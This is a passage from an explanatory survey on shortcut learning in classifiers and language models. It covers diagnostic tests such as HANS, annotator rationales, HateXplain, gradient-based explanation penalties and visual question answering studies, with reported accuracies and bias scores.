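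The altered test is much better evidence. Niven and Kao added a copy of each question with the claim negated, making the other warrant correct. For the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the second warrant is correct. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a classifier can't pick the correct one from its wording alone. BERT's best accuracy across runs fell from 77% to 53%, and its median accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, which is chance.

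Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension is slightly stronger than the test supports. Any classifier that overlooks the negation in the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get half the questions right, even if it handles the rest of the argument sensibly. But a reader who doesn't notice whether the claim is that Google *is* or *isn't* a monopoly has hardly understood the argument, and BERT's 77% score was no evidence that BERT understood it.

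### Training on the diagnostic examples

McCoy and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs to the training data. These pairs were built from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none of them appeared in HANS itself. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about what such a recovery means. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) takes it as a sign that the original data lacked variety and that the model had no basic weakness. This fits the evidence that BERT could already tell subjects from objects and only needed to learn that the difference mattered. But BERT could instead have learned the right answer for each template, which would be a second shortcut.

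McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out, then tested BERT on the omitted templates. The results varied widely.

| Pair from a template left out of the added training data | Entailment? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably the artists saw the authors." / "The artists saw the authors." | No | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." / "The lawyers advised the manager." | Yes | 100% | 96% |
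| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." / "The senators ran." | No | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." / "The banker ran." | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | No | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | Yes | 100% | 0% |

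The first two rows look like a real correction. Neither template was in the added data, but BERT now treated "probably" and "certainly" differently, as it should. In the next two rows, it went from usually accepting the clause to almost always rejecting it. That is right after "unless" but wrong after "because", so reporting only the "unless" row would have made the change look like a success.

The passive sentences are the clearest case of a second shortcut. In separate runs, McCoy and colleagues left each of the two passive templates out of the added data. When the remaining passives were entailments, BERT labeled the withheld ones as entailments too, and when the remaining passives were non-entailments, it labeled all the withheld ones as non-entailments. A classifier that used who helped whom would have labeled both templates correctly.

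They also tried other researchers' dataset of comparisons, with sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Where overlap was misleading, the added training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, like most of those in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, turned this into a general method of training a model on one set of diagnostic examples and testing it on another that differs in a single respect. They first taught BERT that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same, while "I baked him" does not follow from either. BERT then did well on verbs it had not seen in these examples, but less well when it was trained on simple sentences and tested on complicated ones.

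Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT to compare numbers, for example to recognize that "more than 7 years" implies "more than 2 years". With enough examples, it did very well on new sentences with numbers from the same range. By the reasoning of *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, this would mean that the problem was only in the data. But after 20,000 examples with numbers from 30 to 49, BERT still got less than 70% right when the numbers were from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. The researchers suspect that it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

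Other researchers found the same problem. Niven and Kao report that BERT did better than chance after training on questions with negated claims, but only by using new cues that involved the claim and the warrant together. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found that training on altered examples improved accuracy on other altered examples but lowered it on the original test. The paper suggests that the model first used quirks of one dataset and then switched to quirks of the other.

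So passing HANS after training on its templates is poor evidence that a model now answers for the right reason. Success is more convincing on examples that differ from the added training examples in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a new verb or a larger number, and BERT only partly succeeded on such examples. Even full success would rule out only the shortcuts that give wrong answers on those examples.

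### Newer language models

BERT is tiny by current standards, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but they are easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) used standard fine-tuning on BERT and got between 1% and 10% on the three parts of HANS where the heuristics fail. The best method it tried for reducing reliance on shortcuts raised overall accuracy from 52% to 65%.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six much larger models from Meta and Mistral, before they were trained to be assistants. The models did poorly on HANS when given only the question, and far better when the prompt also included a few solved examples. Larger models generally did better, and almost none of HANS appeared in the training data that the researchers checked. But the solved examples came from HANS itself, so the dispute about training on diagnostic examples also applies here, in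 a milder form. The overall score also combines accuracy on examples where "entailment" is correct with accuracy on those where it is wrong, which HANS was built to compare, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

The same problem affects the 52.3% that *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model. That figure could come from guessing or from relying on overlap almost every time. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) looked only at pairs where overlap misleads, and found that language models often assigned low confidence to the right answer after ordinary fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) also lists high word overlap among the features that push language models toward a particular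 answer.

Stronger models have done well on a test with the same logic but a different shortcut. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 language models 160 short logical arguments whose conclusions could be valid but unbelievable, or believable but invalid. An argument such as "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. The researchers scored each answer twice, once against logic and once against believability.

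The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly always right about the logic, and their answers matched believability about as often as expected by chance. But two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, gave answers that matched believability more often than logic, by 8.5 and 14.5 percentage points.

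## Asking annotators to mark the evidence

Heatmaps and altered test sets help researchers find wrong reasons in a trained classifier. Researchers have also tried to supply the right reasons during training, by asking annotators to mark the evidence for each label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced this method in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* and called the marked phrases “rationales”.

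The purpose of marking evidence was to save annotators' time, not to catch shortcuts. A film review has hundreds of words, and the label "positive" doesn't show which ones matter, so a classifier needs many reviews to learn this from labels alone. An annotator already has to find some of the evidence to choose the label, so marking it should take little extra effort.

### Contrast documents

Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and held back 200 for testing. One of the researchers marked rationales in the other 1,800, averaging 8.55 per review. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark phrases, such as "the romance was enchanting", that would tell someone to see or avoid the film. They had to mark enough to be convincing, but they could skim plot summaries and didn't have to find every such phrase.

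For each rationale, the researchers made a contrast document by deleting that phrase from the review. The shortened review may still be clearly positive, but a good classifier should classify it as positive with less confidence.

Their classifier, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. If x stands for the review and w for the weights, the total is w·x, and a total above zero means "positive". Training looks for small weights that satisfy

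w·x ≥ 1

for every positive review. For each contrast document v made from a positive review, Zaidan and colleagues added a second constraint:

w·x − w·v ≥ μ

Here μ is the margin by which the classifier must be more confident of the original review. For negative reviews, both constraints apply with the signs reversed. Real reviews rarely allow all the constraints to hold, so training penalizes violations rather than forbidding them.

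In the invented review "This Pixar film is a delight," an annotator marks "delight". If the classifier gives "Pixar" a weight of 1, "delight" a weight of 0.1 and the other words 0, the review scores 1.1, which satisfies the first constraint. Without "delight" it scores 1.0, a difference of 0.1. If μ is 0.5, training has to raise the weight of "delight" to at least 0.5. It can then lower the weight of "Pixar" to 0.5, and the review still scores 1.

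"Pixar" is a shortcut, since it may appear more often in good reviews but expresses no opinion. The second constraint makes the classifier use "delight", but doesn't stop it from using "Pixar" too. Weights of 1 and 0.5 would satisfy both constraints, and only the general preference for small weights reduces the weight on "Pixar". Later methods directly penalize the use of wrong evidence.

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. When only half of the reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. The test set was small, so the full gain amounts to about seven reviews. The gain was still statistically significant, and the researchers averaged it over nine overlapping training sets.

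Three of four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to mark rationales and a label as to choose the label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If the time doubles, annotating 800 reviews with rationales takes about as long as labeling 1,600 without them. Training on the 800 gave 89.3% accuracy and training on the 1,600 gave 88.5%, so rationales seem to save a real but modest amount of annotation time.

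### What the annotators left out

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Deleting all the rationales from the training reviews lowered accuracy considerably, so the annotator had evidently marked much of the useful evidence. But training on the rationales alone lowered accuracy even more.

They conclude that the unmarked text also contains useful evidence, which makes sense because annotators were told not to mark everything. Training a classifier only on highlights also leaves out the plot summaries and other filler that make up much of a real review. Some of the unmarked evidence was probably praise or criticism that the annotator skipped, and some may have been shortcuts like "Pixar". We can't tell the two apart from the accuracy figures. A classifier may therefore have a good reason for relying on a word that nobody marked.

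The annotators also differed in what they marked. Four people (two students, A1 and A2, and two of the researchers, AX and AY) marked rationales in the same reviews. The table gives the percentage of each person's rationales that another person also marked.

| Annotator | Rationales per review | Also marked by A1 | By A2 | By AX | By AY | By anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
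| A2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
| AX | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| AY | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

AY marked more than twice as many phrases as A1, so AY's phrases overlapped with most of A1's, but most of AY's had no match among A1's. The measure is also lenient, because it counts any overlap between two phrases as agreement. Any two of the annotators chose the same label for 92% to 97% of the reviews, so they agreed much more on the labels than on the evidence for them.

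The annotators sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same words. AX marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and AY marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative.

### Automatic and self-selected rationales

*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the contrast documents with a model of how a person marks a review. The model assumes that annotators tend to mark words that strongly support the label, and it also learns their habits, such as ending a highlight at a punctuation mark. Training fits word weights that make both the labels and the marks likely. With 100 training reviews, this raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for each of four annotators. The method usually worked best when the marking habits were learned from the same annotator who had marked the training reviews.

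They took one precaution that matters for later work. If the model had learned directly that people mark the word "great", it would have predicted the marks well without changing how it classified reviews. They therefore let it predict marks on particular words only through the weights it used for classifying, except for a few words such as "not" and "very".

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, asked whether people had to mark the rationales. They went back to contrast documents and made rationales from sentences whose opinion words matched the label. They found those words with either a list of positive and negative words or OpinionFinder, a program that detects opinions. As a control, they also made rationales from a random quarter of the sentences.

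| Rationales | Overlap with human rationales (F-score) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Random sentences | 27.3% | 90.00% |
| Word list | 52.6% | 91.39% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5% | 91.78% |
| Human | – | 91.61% |
| Human and OpinionFinder | – | 92.50% |

The F-score is high only if the automatic rationales include most of the human ones and little else. OpinionFinder's rationales helped the classifier as much as the human ones did, although the two sets overlapped only moderately. A classifier can therefore benefit from good evidence that differs from what a particular person would mark.

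The random sentences, which served as a control with meaningless reasons, produced nearly half of the gain. But 29% of them overlapped with human rationales, so they weren't entirely meaningless. On product reviews, random sentences did as well as the other automatic rationales. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect this is because most sentences in a short product review express an opinion, so almost any of them is a fair rationale.

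In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a model that selects its own rationale. One part picks out a few words, and another predicts the label from those words. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) write in *HateXplain* that it produces good rationales without any annotations. But the model learns to select whatever helps it predict the label, so a similar model for images could select the source tag in the horse photographs.

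### HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues applied human rationales to hate speech detection. This task is closer to language model safety than classifying film reviews is, because the classifier has to separate harmful text from harmless text that mentions the same groups and often uses the same words.

HateXplain collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three online workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named the groups it targeted. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post had about 23.

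The researchers used these marks to train BERT's attention, weights that control how much information the network takes from each word. They added a term to the training loss penalizing differences between the attention and the workers' combined marks. For normal posts, which had no marks, the target was equal attention to every word.

To measure bias, they grouped hateful and offensive posts together as toxic and compared them with normal posts. Each bias score in the table below combines the scores for ten groups, giving more weight to low ones. A group's score is roughly the chance that the classifier rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. Agreement with human rationales is an F-score for individual words.

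| Measure | BERT trained on labels | BERT also trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Bias: both posts mention the group | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| Bias: only the normal post mentions the group | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| Bias: only the toxic post mentions the group | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Agreement with human rationales, using attention | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Agreement with human rationales, using LIME | 0.468 | 0.452 |

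The second bias score matters most for harmless posts, because it falls when a classifier treats a group's name as a sign of hate. This score improved and accuracy rose slightly, but the explanations agreed less with the human rationales. This was true even of explanations taken from the attention, which the researchers had trained to match the rationales. In an older and less accurate network, the same training improved the agreement and two of the bias scores but lowered the second bias score from 0.662 to 0.636.

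BERT's bias scores therefore improved without better agreement with the annotators' marks. Mathew and colleagues attribute the improvement to the group names among the marked words. The treatment of normal posts may also have helped, since training the network to attend equally to every word in them discourages it from singling out a group's name.

### Better agreement without better behavior

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, found the opposite pattern on the same posts. They trained one of BERT's attention heads (the components that compute attention) to match the words that at least half of the workers had marked, and varied the strength of this training from zero to 100.

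Agreement rose from 0.019 to 0.572. This score counts a match only when the shared words make up more than half of all the words that either side marked. Accuracy went from 68.4% to 70.0%, but it rose and fell by similar amounts in between. The three bias scores changed by less than 0.004.

Eilertsen and colleagues take the better agreement as a sign that the model learned to focus on the evidence people use. One post compared letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. The workers had called it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". After the training, the model's attention moved to these words and the probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, although the model still labelled the post "offensive".

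This is encouraging, but the overall results suggest that the training mostly changed the explanation. BERT has 144 attention heads, and one can learn to attend to the right words while the others work much as before. Zaidan and Eisner had tried to prevent this. If agreement can rise thirtyfold while accuracy and bias hardly change, high agreement is weak evidence that a model is right for the right reasons.

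Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, reimplemented this method and also tried it with randomly sampled words. On the English posts, accuracy was 69.6% with the human rationales and 65.9% with random words. On Instagram comments in Portuguese, it was 90.4% with either. Eilertsen and colleagues got 68.4% in English without rationales, so the random words seem to have lowered accuracy more (by 2.5 points) than the human rationales raised it (by 1.2 points).

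Oddly, though, in the English comparison, agreement with the human rationales was slightly higher after training on random words (0.557) than after training on the human rationales themselves (0.539). Either the random words overlapped heavily with the human rationales or this score is a poor measure of agreement.

Other recent studies are more positive. Vargas, Trager and Alves (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, trained a detector on words that annotators had marked as morally relevant in Brazilian Portuguese texts. They report better performance and explanations, with no significant change in fairness. (Expert rubrics for moral reasoning, which developers use with language models, are a more elaborate version of the same idea.)

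Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, found that agreement depends on the group that a post targets. An average agreement score can therefore hide poor explanations for posts about a particular group. They narrowed the gap between groups, and improved accuracy, by training the network on rationales while discouraging it from encoding which group a post was about. Making the predictions fairer did not close the gap by itself.

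### Whose evidence?

Agreement also depends on how researchers ask for the marks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave online workers sentences from film reviews with seven sets of instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words when asked for those whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when the instructions included examples with long highlighted phrases.

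The instructions also changed which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee scored several methods on how well they agreed with the workers' marks, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the first instructions, a method called integrated gradients scored 0.47 and the plain gradient 0.42. With the long examples, integrated gradients scored 0.34 and the plain gradient 0.41. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the workers' marks.

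Annotators given identical instructions still mark different evidence, and more careful annotation may not remove the differences. Muscato and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 on the rationales in HateXplain and 0.62 on the Portuguese ones, on a similar scale. They suggest training on graded marks, which preserve the disagreement, instead of keeping only the words that a majority chose. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) reports systematic differences between the rationales of six groups, balanced by age and ethnicity. The 16 language models tested agreed best with older annotators, white annotators or both. A developer who uses agreement as a target is therefore also choosing whose reasons count, perhaps without noticing.

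Some annotators mark evidence carelessly. In Chiang and Lee's study, some workers highlighted only the first word or picked words at random, and strict recruitment requirements reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Careful annotators can also mark poor evidence. In HateXplain, "white" was among the three content words that workers marked most often in offensive posts, although the word is harmless in most sentences. A classifier that learned to treat it as evidence of offense would agree with the annotators but misjudge many harmless posts.

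Justifying a label is also different from reaching it. The annotator who marked the 1,800 film reviews was looking for support for existing labels, and Chiang and Lee's workers saw the right answer before they began. In HateXplain, the person who highlighted the words in a post had not always labeled it. Human rationales, like a model's, can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, found that people preferred the explanations of models trained on human rationales. This is expected, since the training rewards explanations that resemble people's own. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that the preference cannot show that the explanations are faithful. Poor agreement between a model's explanations and human rationales is more useful, because it gives a reason to investigate, as it did with the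 source tag.

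## Penalizing wrong reasons during training

Zaidan and colleagues used contrast documents to push a classifier to use the phrases that annotators had marked, but it could still use a shortcut as well. In Ross and colleagues' method, someone instead marks the evidence that a model should not use, and training penalizes the model for responding to it. This method is called explanation regularization, and most later versions start from Ross and colleagues' loss function.

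### The loss

A training loss measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Ross and colleagues add up three terms:

- Right answers: −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ
- Right reasons: λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²
- Small weights: λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes training examples, k categories and j features. The "right answers" term is the usual loss for a classifier. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to category k. The term is small when the correct category gets a high probability. The "small weights" term, also standard, penalizes large weights θ, which tends to keep a model simple.

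The "right reasons" term was new. The mask A is 1 where a feature should be irrelevant to an example and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is the gradient that older heatmap methods use, here applied to the log probabilities. The term grows when the model responds to a feature that A marks as irrelevant, and λ₁ sets the term's weight.

Take a classifier with two features and two categories, where the second feature is forbidden. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns the result into a probability p for one category, which leaves 1 − p for the other. If x₂ increases slightly, log p changes at the rate (1 − p)w₂ and log(1 − p) at the rate −pw₂. The sum is (1 − 2p)w₂, so the penalty for this example is

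λ₁[(1 − 2p)w₂]²

With p = 0.9 and w₂ = 2, the penalty is 2.56λ₁. If training lowers w₂ to 0.5 and raises w₁ enough to keep p at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.16λ₁. The answer is the same but now depends mostly on the permitted feature.

At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight, even though this is where a small change in x₂ affects the probability most. With w₂ = 2, the probability changes at a rate of 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.18 when p is 0.9. The zero penalty hardly matters in this small classifier, since all examples share the same w₂ and the penalty on the confidently classified ones will shrink it. It could matter more in a large network, which can respond to a feature in some inputs and not in others. Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of only the predicted category's log probability, which removes the zero at 0.5, and found the results comparable.

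They also do not reward large gradients on good evidence, because nobody knows how large these gradients should be, and they should often be small when the prediction is confident. They penalize forbidden features instead of deleting them because the people who fill in the mask make mistakes.

λ₁ is hard to set because developers usually choose such a number by testing on held-out data, and if that data contains the same shortcut as the training data, a model that uses the shortcut will score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the model's predictions were no better than guessing.

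### Digits, irises and colored squares

The ordinary network had scored 55% on the test with handwritten digits and misleading gray patches. Penalizing reliance on the patches raised the score to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without patches.

A second experiment joined two unrelated datasets. Each of 100 examples combined four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumor, and either set could predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test examples, but 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements. After training with a penalty for relying on those measurements, it did almost equally well with and without them.

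The third task used 5-by-5 pictures of colored squares. Two rules separated the categories equally well. One was that all four corners had the same color, and the other was that the three middle squares of the top row all had different colors. The network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues penalized it for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead, though this took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty annotated pictures were enough if every batch (the small group of examples used for each update) included some of them. With a weaker penalty or fewer annotations, the network often used a mixture of the two rules.

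The experiment with colored squares is the best evidence that the content of the mask matters, since penalizing one rule made the network switch to the other. Better generalization alone would be weaker evidence, because Ross and colleagues note that it can also come from a mask that forbids every feature, which merely makes a model less sensitive to its inputs.

### Searching for other reasons without annotations

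Often nobody knows which evidence is wrong. For these cases, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models that each have to find a different reason:

1. Train a model with no mask.
2. For each training example, find the features with the largest gradients (in most experiments, at least 0.67 times the largest one) and add them to the mask.
3. Train a new model with this mask.
4. Repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

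An expert then looks at the models and picks the one with the best reasons. On the colored squares, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because no rule was left. On the digits with patches, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without patches, but by the last round some models were relying on the patches again.

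This is a sensible approach when annotations are missing, but it still needs someone who can recognize a good reason. For the classifier that predicts sex from retinal photographs, the search might produce several accurate models, but no eye specialist could say which to keep.

### Groups of pixels and corrections from experts

Penalizing pixels one at a time works poorly for shortcuts that involve many pixels together. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the part that comes from everything else, and carries both through to the final score. The penalty applies to the group's part of that score.

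One test of the contextual decomposition penalty used images of digits, where each digit had its own color in training and an inverted color in the test. A single pixel shows only color, while groups of pixels also show shape, so the penalty was applied to the contribution of single pixels. An ordinary network and one trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty both had a test accuracy of 0.2%. The network trained with the contextual decomposition penalty reached 31.0%, which is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below what a network that had learned the shapes would score.

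Rieger and colleagues also tested their penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colorful patch next to them and none of the cancers did, so an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the F-score from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training raised it to 0.59, so most of the gain was possible without using explanations. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but memory limits kept the researchers from tuning it fully.

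The memory problem arises because training follows the gradient of the loss, and when the loss itself contains a gradient, the computer has to work out a gradient of a gradient. Contextual decomposition avoids this, but *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that the method needs custom rules for each type of layer and may be difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include today's language models.

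Forbidding a feature because it is usually considered a wrong reason can make a developer miss an improvement, as one of Rieger and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained networks to predict which defendants would commit another crime. The ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white defendants who did not. Hiding race hardly helped (44% and 23%). Training the network to give race *more* importance lowered both figures, to 39% and 20%, perhaps because the other features mean different things in the two groups.

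In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have an expert check the model's evidence during training. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows its evidence as a heatmap. If the label is right but the evidence is wrong, the expert marks the bad evidence. The researchers then either apply the gradient penalty or add counterexamples, copies of the picture with the marked part scrambled and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with misleading patches, adding one counterexample per picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Adding three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty.

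In their main case, a network told diseased sugar beet leaves from healthy ones with 99% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious. Its heatmaps showed that it recognized diseased samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant scientist judged that the background was never a good reason for a classification, so the researchers penalized the network for relying on it. They applied the penalty in the last convolutional layer, where units respond to larger visual patterns than single pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%. But when they replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform average color, the corrected network got 82% right, while the original got 50%, which is chance.

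They also retrained a classifier on the horse photographs with the source tag. Afterwards its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy on five categories fell from 78% to 73%. The heatmaps are less convincing evidence than the sugar beet result, which comes from an intervention, because the training had penalized the same kind of explanation that produced them. Cutting the tag out of the pictures would have been a better check.

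In a study with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations lowered trust in a model even when all its predictions had become correct. Training that repairs only the explanation may therefore lead people to trust a model that still relies on a shortcut.

### Flat at the training points

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes one way this can happen. The penalty checks the gradient only at the training examples, so it can miss how the model responds between them.

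Suppose a shortcut x is 0 in some training pictures and 1 in the others, and the model adds 3x² − 2x³ to its score. The slope of this term, 6x − 6x², is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is also zero. But the term rises from 0 to 1 between them, so the score still depends on the shortcut.

Heo and colleagues prove that, for a standard family of smooth functions, changing the forbidden feature can still change the output even with zero gradients at all the training points, unless the functions are very smooth. Developers can force a network to be smoother, for example by penalizing large weights more heavily, but this can also make it respond less to good evidence.

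Their alternative is to change the forbidden features during training and still require the right answer. For each example, the program searches for the change that most worsens the model's prediction and trains on that. This tests a range of values instead of one point. With many forbidden features, the search becomes difficult and will miss some harmful combinations, so they also combined this method with the gradient penalty.

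| Training | Digits with a decoy image (average accuracy) | Sugar beet leaves (accuracy in the worse category) | Skin lesions (accuracy in the worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Harmful changes | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination helped most on the digit images, where the decoy filled half of every picture. On the leaf images, changing the background alone worked slightly better than the combination.

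In the skin experiments, penalizing the wrong reason also made the network miss more cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Contextual decomposition had much the same effect. Combining the two methods limited the loss, but accuracy on cancers was still only 70.4%. Until someone builds a better alternative, a hospital might reasonably prefer the unpenalized network, which relies on the wrong reason but misses fewer cancers.

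### The names of social groups

Classifiers for toxic and hateful language use the names of social groups as a shortcut, and these names are easy to list. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%.

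They penalized the importance of such words, measured with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Afterwards the two sentences scored 14.1% and 14.4%, and accuracy on the original test rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. Replacing all the group names with one neutral symbol also removed the bias, but it lowered the F-score for toxic comments from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752. The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, or to six with a rougher calculation.

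Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did something similar with BERT and posts from Gab. They compiled 25 group names from the words that a simpler classifier relied on most. They measured a name's importance by masking it and averaging the change in the score over many versions of the surrounding words. This average measures what the name contributes regardless of the sentence, so BERT could still learn, despite the penalty, that a name is hateful in combination with particular words.

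To count false alarms, they used 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned these groups and that they assumed contained no hate speech.

| Training | F-score on Gab posts | Share of hateful posts found | New York Times articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7 | 69.4% | 90.1% |

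The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the names did, and BERT found more of the hateful posts with the penalty than with the names deleted. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the ordinary classifier's F-score varied by about three points between training runs.

Both studies compared their penalty with removing the names. Penalizing random words would have been another useful comparison. But the penalty had its effect where the mask was meant to direct it, and it is hard to see how a general improvement in training could have moved "I am gay" from 91.5% to 14.1% while leaving other comments nearly unaffected.

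### Random reasons that worked just as well

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture, but such models often ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "What color is the banana?" without using the picture. A test called VQA-CP makes this shortcut fail by changing how often each answer is correct, so that the most common answer in training may be rare in the test.

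Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both use human annotations of the regions that matter for a question. HINT penalizes the model when its gradients rank the regions differently from how people rank them. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Their success seemed to prove that training models on good reasons makes them use the right regions.

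Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the human scores reversed, so that the model learned to look at irrelevant regions. In other versions, they gave the regions random scores, either fixed at the start or drawn again on every pass through the data.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
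| None (baseline model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those that people chose | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between human, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The models trained on human regions also tended to get the same questions right as the other models, with an overlap of about 90%.

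Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and human regions, and by similar or larger amounts with the bad regions. The extra penalty seems to have disrupted what the model had learned about which answers were common, which helps on a test where those answers are misleading. On a dataset where the same answers are common in both training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

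Shrestha and colleagues confirmed this with a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero. When they applied it to only 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%.

They also checked whether the models relied on relevant image regions, counting a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this criterion. These shares were higher than when the models were trained with irrelevant or random regions, so the human annotations did change which regions the models relied on, but not enough to affect accuracy.

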